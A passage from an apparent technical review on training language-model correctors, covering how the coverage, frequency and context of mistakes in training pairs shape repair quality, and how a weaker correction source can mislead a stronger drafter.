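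### Three conditions for learning to repair a mistake

Even good corrections do little to teach a corrector to repair mistakes that are missing from its training pairs. The pairs should include those mistakes, at a realistic frequency and in realistic contexts. Most experiments change more than one of coverage, frequency and context at once.

Break-It-Fix-It shows most clearly that a corrector can do poorly on mistakes that are rare in its training pairs. Its first corrector repaired nearly all missing colons but less than half of the indentation errors, which are rare in the randomly damaged code it was trained on. CriticGPT had similar gaps.

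The frequency of mistakes in the training drafts matters because a corrector often can't be certain that something is wrong. Suppose an unusual phrase is a mistake in half of the training drafts that contain it, but in only 5% of the drafts that contain it in use. A corrector that has learned the training frequency and can't tell the mistakes from the correct uses will change the phrase half the time. In 100 drafts with the phrase, it will repair an average of 2.5 of the 5 mistakes and damage 47.5 of the 95 correct uses.

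Yang, Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of error frequency when they varied the share of unchanged pairs and found that about 40% worked best. The artificial errors in Cotet and colleagues' grammar pairs and in *Generate Then Correct* also occurred at unrealistic frequencies, but neither experiment tested frequency by itself. Errors in genuine drafts can also occur at unrealistic frequencies, for instance when self-corrective learning drops hard problems or a drafter has memorised its training answers.

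*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* is mainly about context. In multiplication, the injected errors closely matched the models' own mistakes, and the researchers used a separate model's results to adjust how often each type occurred. Even so, most models recognised far fewer natural mistakes than injected ones.

That leaves context as the most likely explanation, although the frequencies did not match perfectly. Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions, so it could do most of the randomly chosen steps, unlike the steps where it made its own mistakes.

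When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on its old drafts, it got worse at correcting its new ones. The mistakes in the new drafts could have differed from the old ones in kind, frequency or context, and the experiment did not test which.

Human edits, reference answers, stronger models' rewrites and higher-scoring samples all keep the drafter's mistakes in their original context. Context becomes a problem for these sources mainly when the drafter or the prompts change. Corruption has to recreate all three conditions, which is why a few thousand real broken snippets helped Break-It-Fix-It's breaker so much.

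### Mistakes that no source detects

All five sources can leave a false statement in the corrected answer. An editor can overlook it, a reference can contain it, and a stronger model can repeat it. A value function can give the top score to an answer that contains it, and a program can start from a supposedly good answer that already includes it. Training on the resulting pair makes the corrector more likely to keep the mistake.

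If the source of the pairs makes a mistake, more pairs from that source reinforce it. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because developers often score the corrector's results with the same kind of source, as Welleck and colleagues did with Perspective API.

The problem grows when the drafter is stronger than the source of the corrections. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) presents a theoretical physics test with solutions written by experts. Several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in each of these cases. In the more favourable of the test's two settings, Astra failed on only one problem.

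Suppose an expert repairs 60% of wrong drafts and changes 3% of right drafts into wrong ones. The table shows the effect of these changes on 100 drafts, leaving out changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Drafter's accuracy | Wrong drafts made right | Right drafts made wrong | Share of these changes that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 95% | 3 | 2.85 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 2.97 | 83% |

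The expert is equally skilled in every row, but the balance worsens as the drafter improves, as it does with a corrector's fix and break rates. In practice, the 60% would probably fall too, because a better drafter's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to find.

A weaker source can still be useful for faults that it detects reliably. A person can notice that a physics answer ignores the requested format without knowing more physics than the drafter. Similarly, Ji and colleagues' corrector made GPT-4's answers less harmful but no more truthful. Automatic checks can also work on a stronger drafter's answers. A program can test code that the test's developer could never have written, though it misses any faults the test doesn't cover.

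When a strong drafter and a weaker source of corrections disagree, examining the disagreement is safer than turning it directly into a training pair. If the physicists' first judgements had gone into a training set, a corrector would have learned to replace several of Astra's right answers with the physicists' mistakes.
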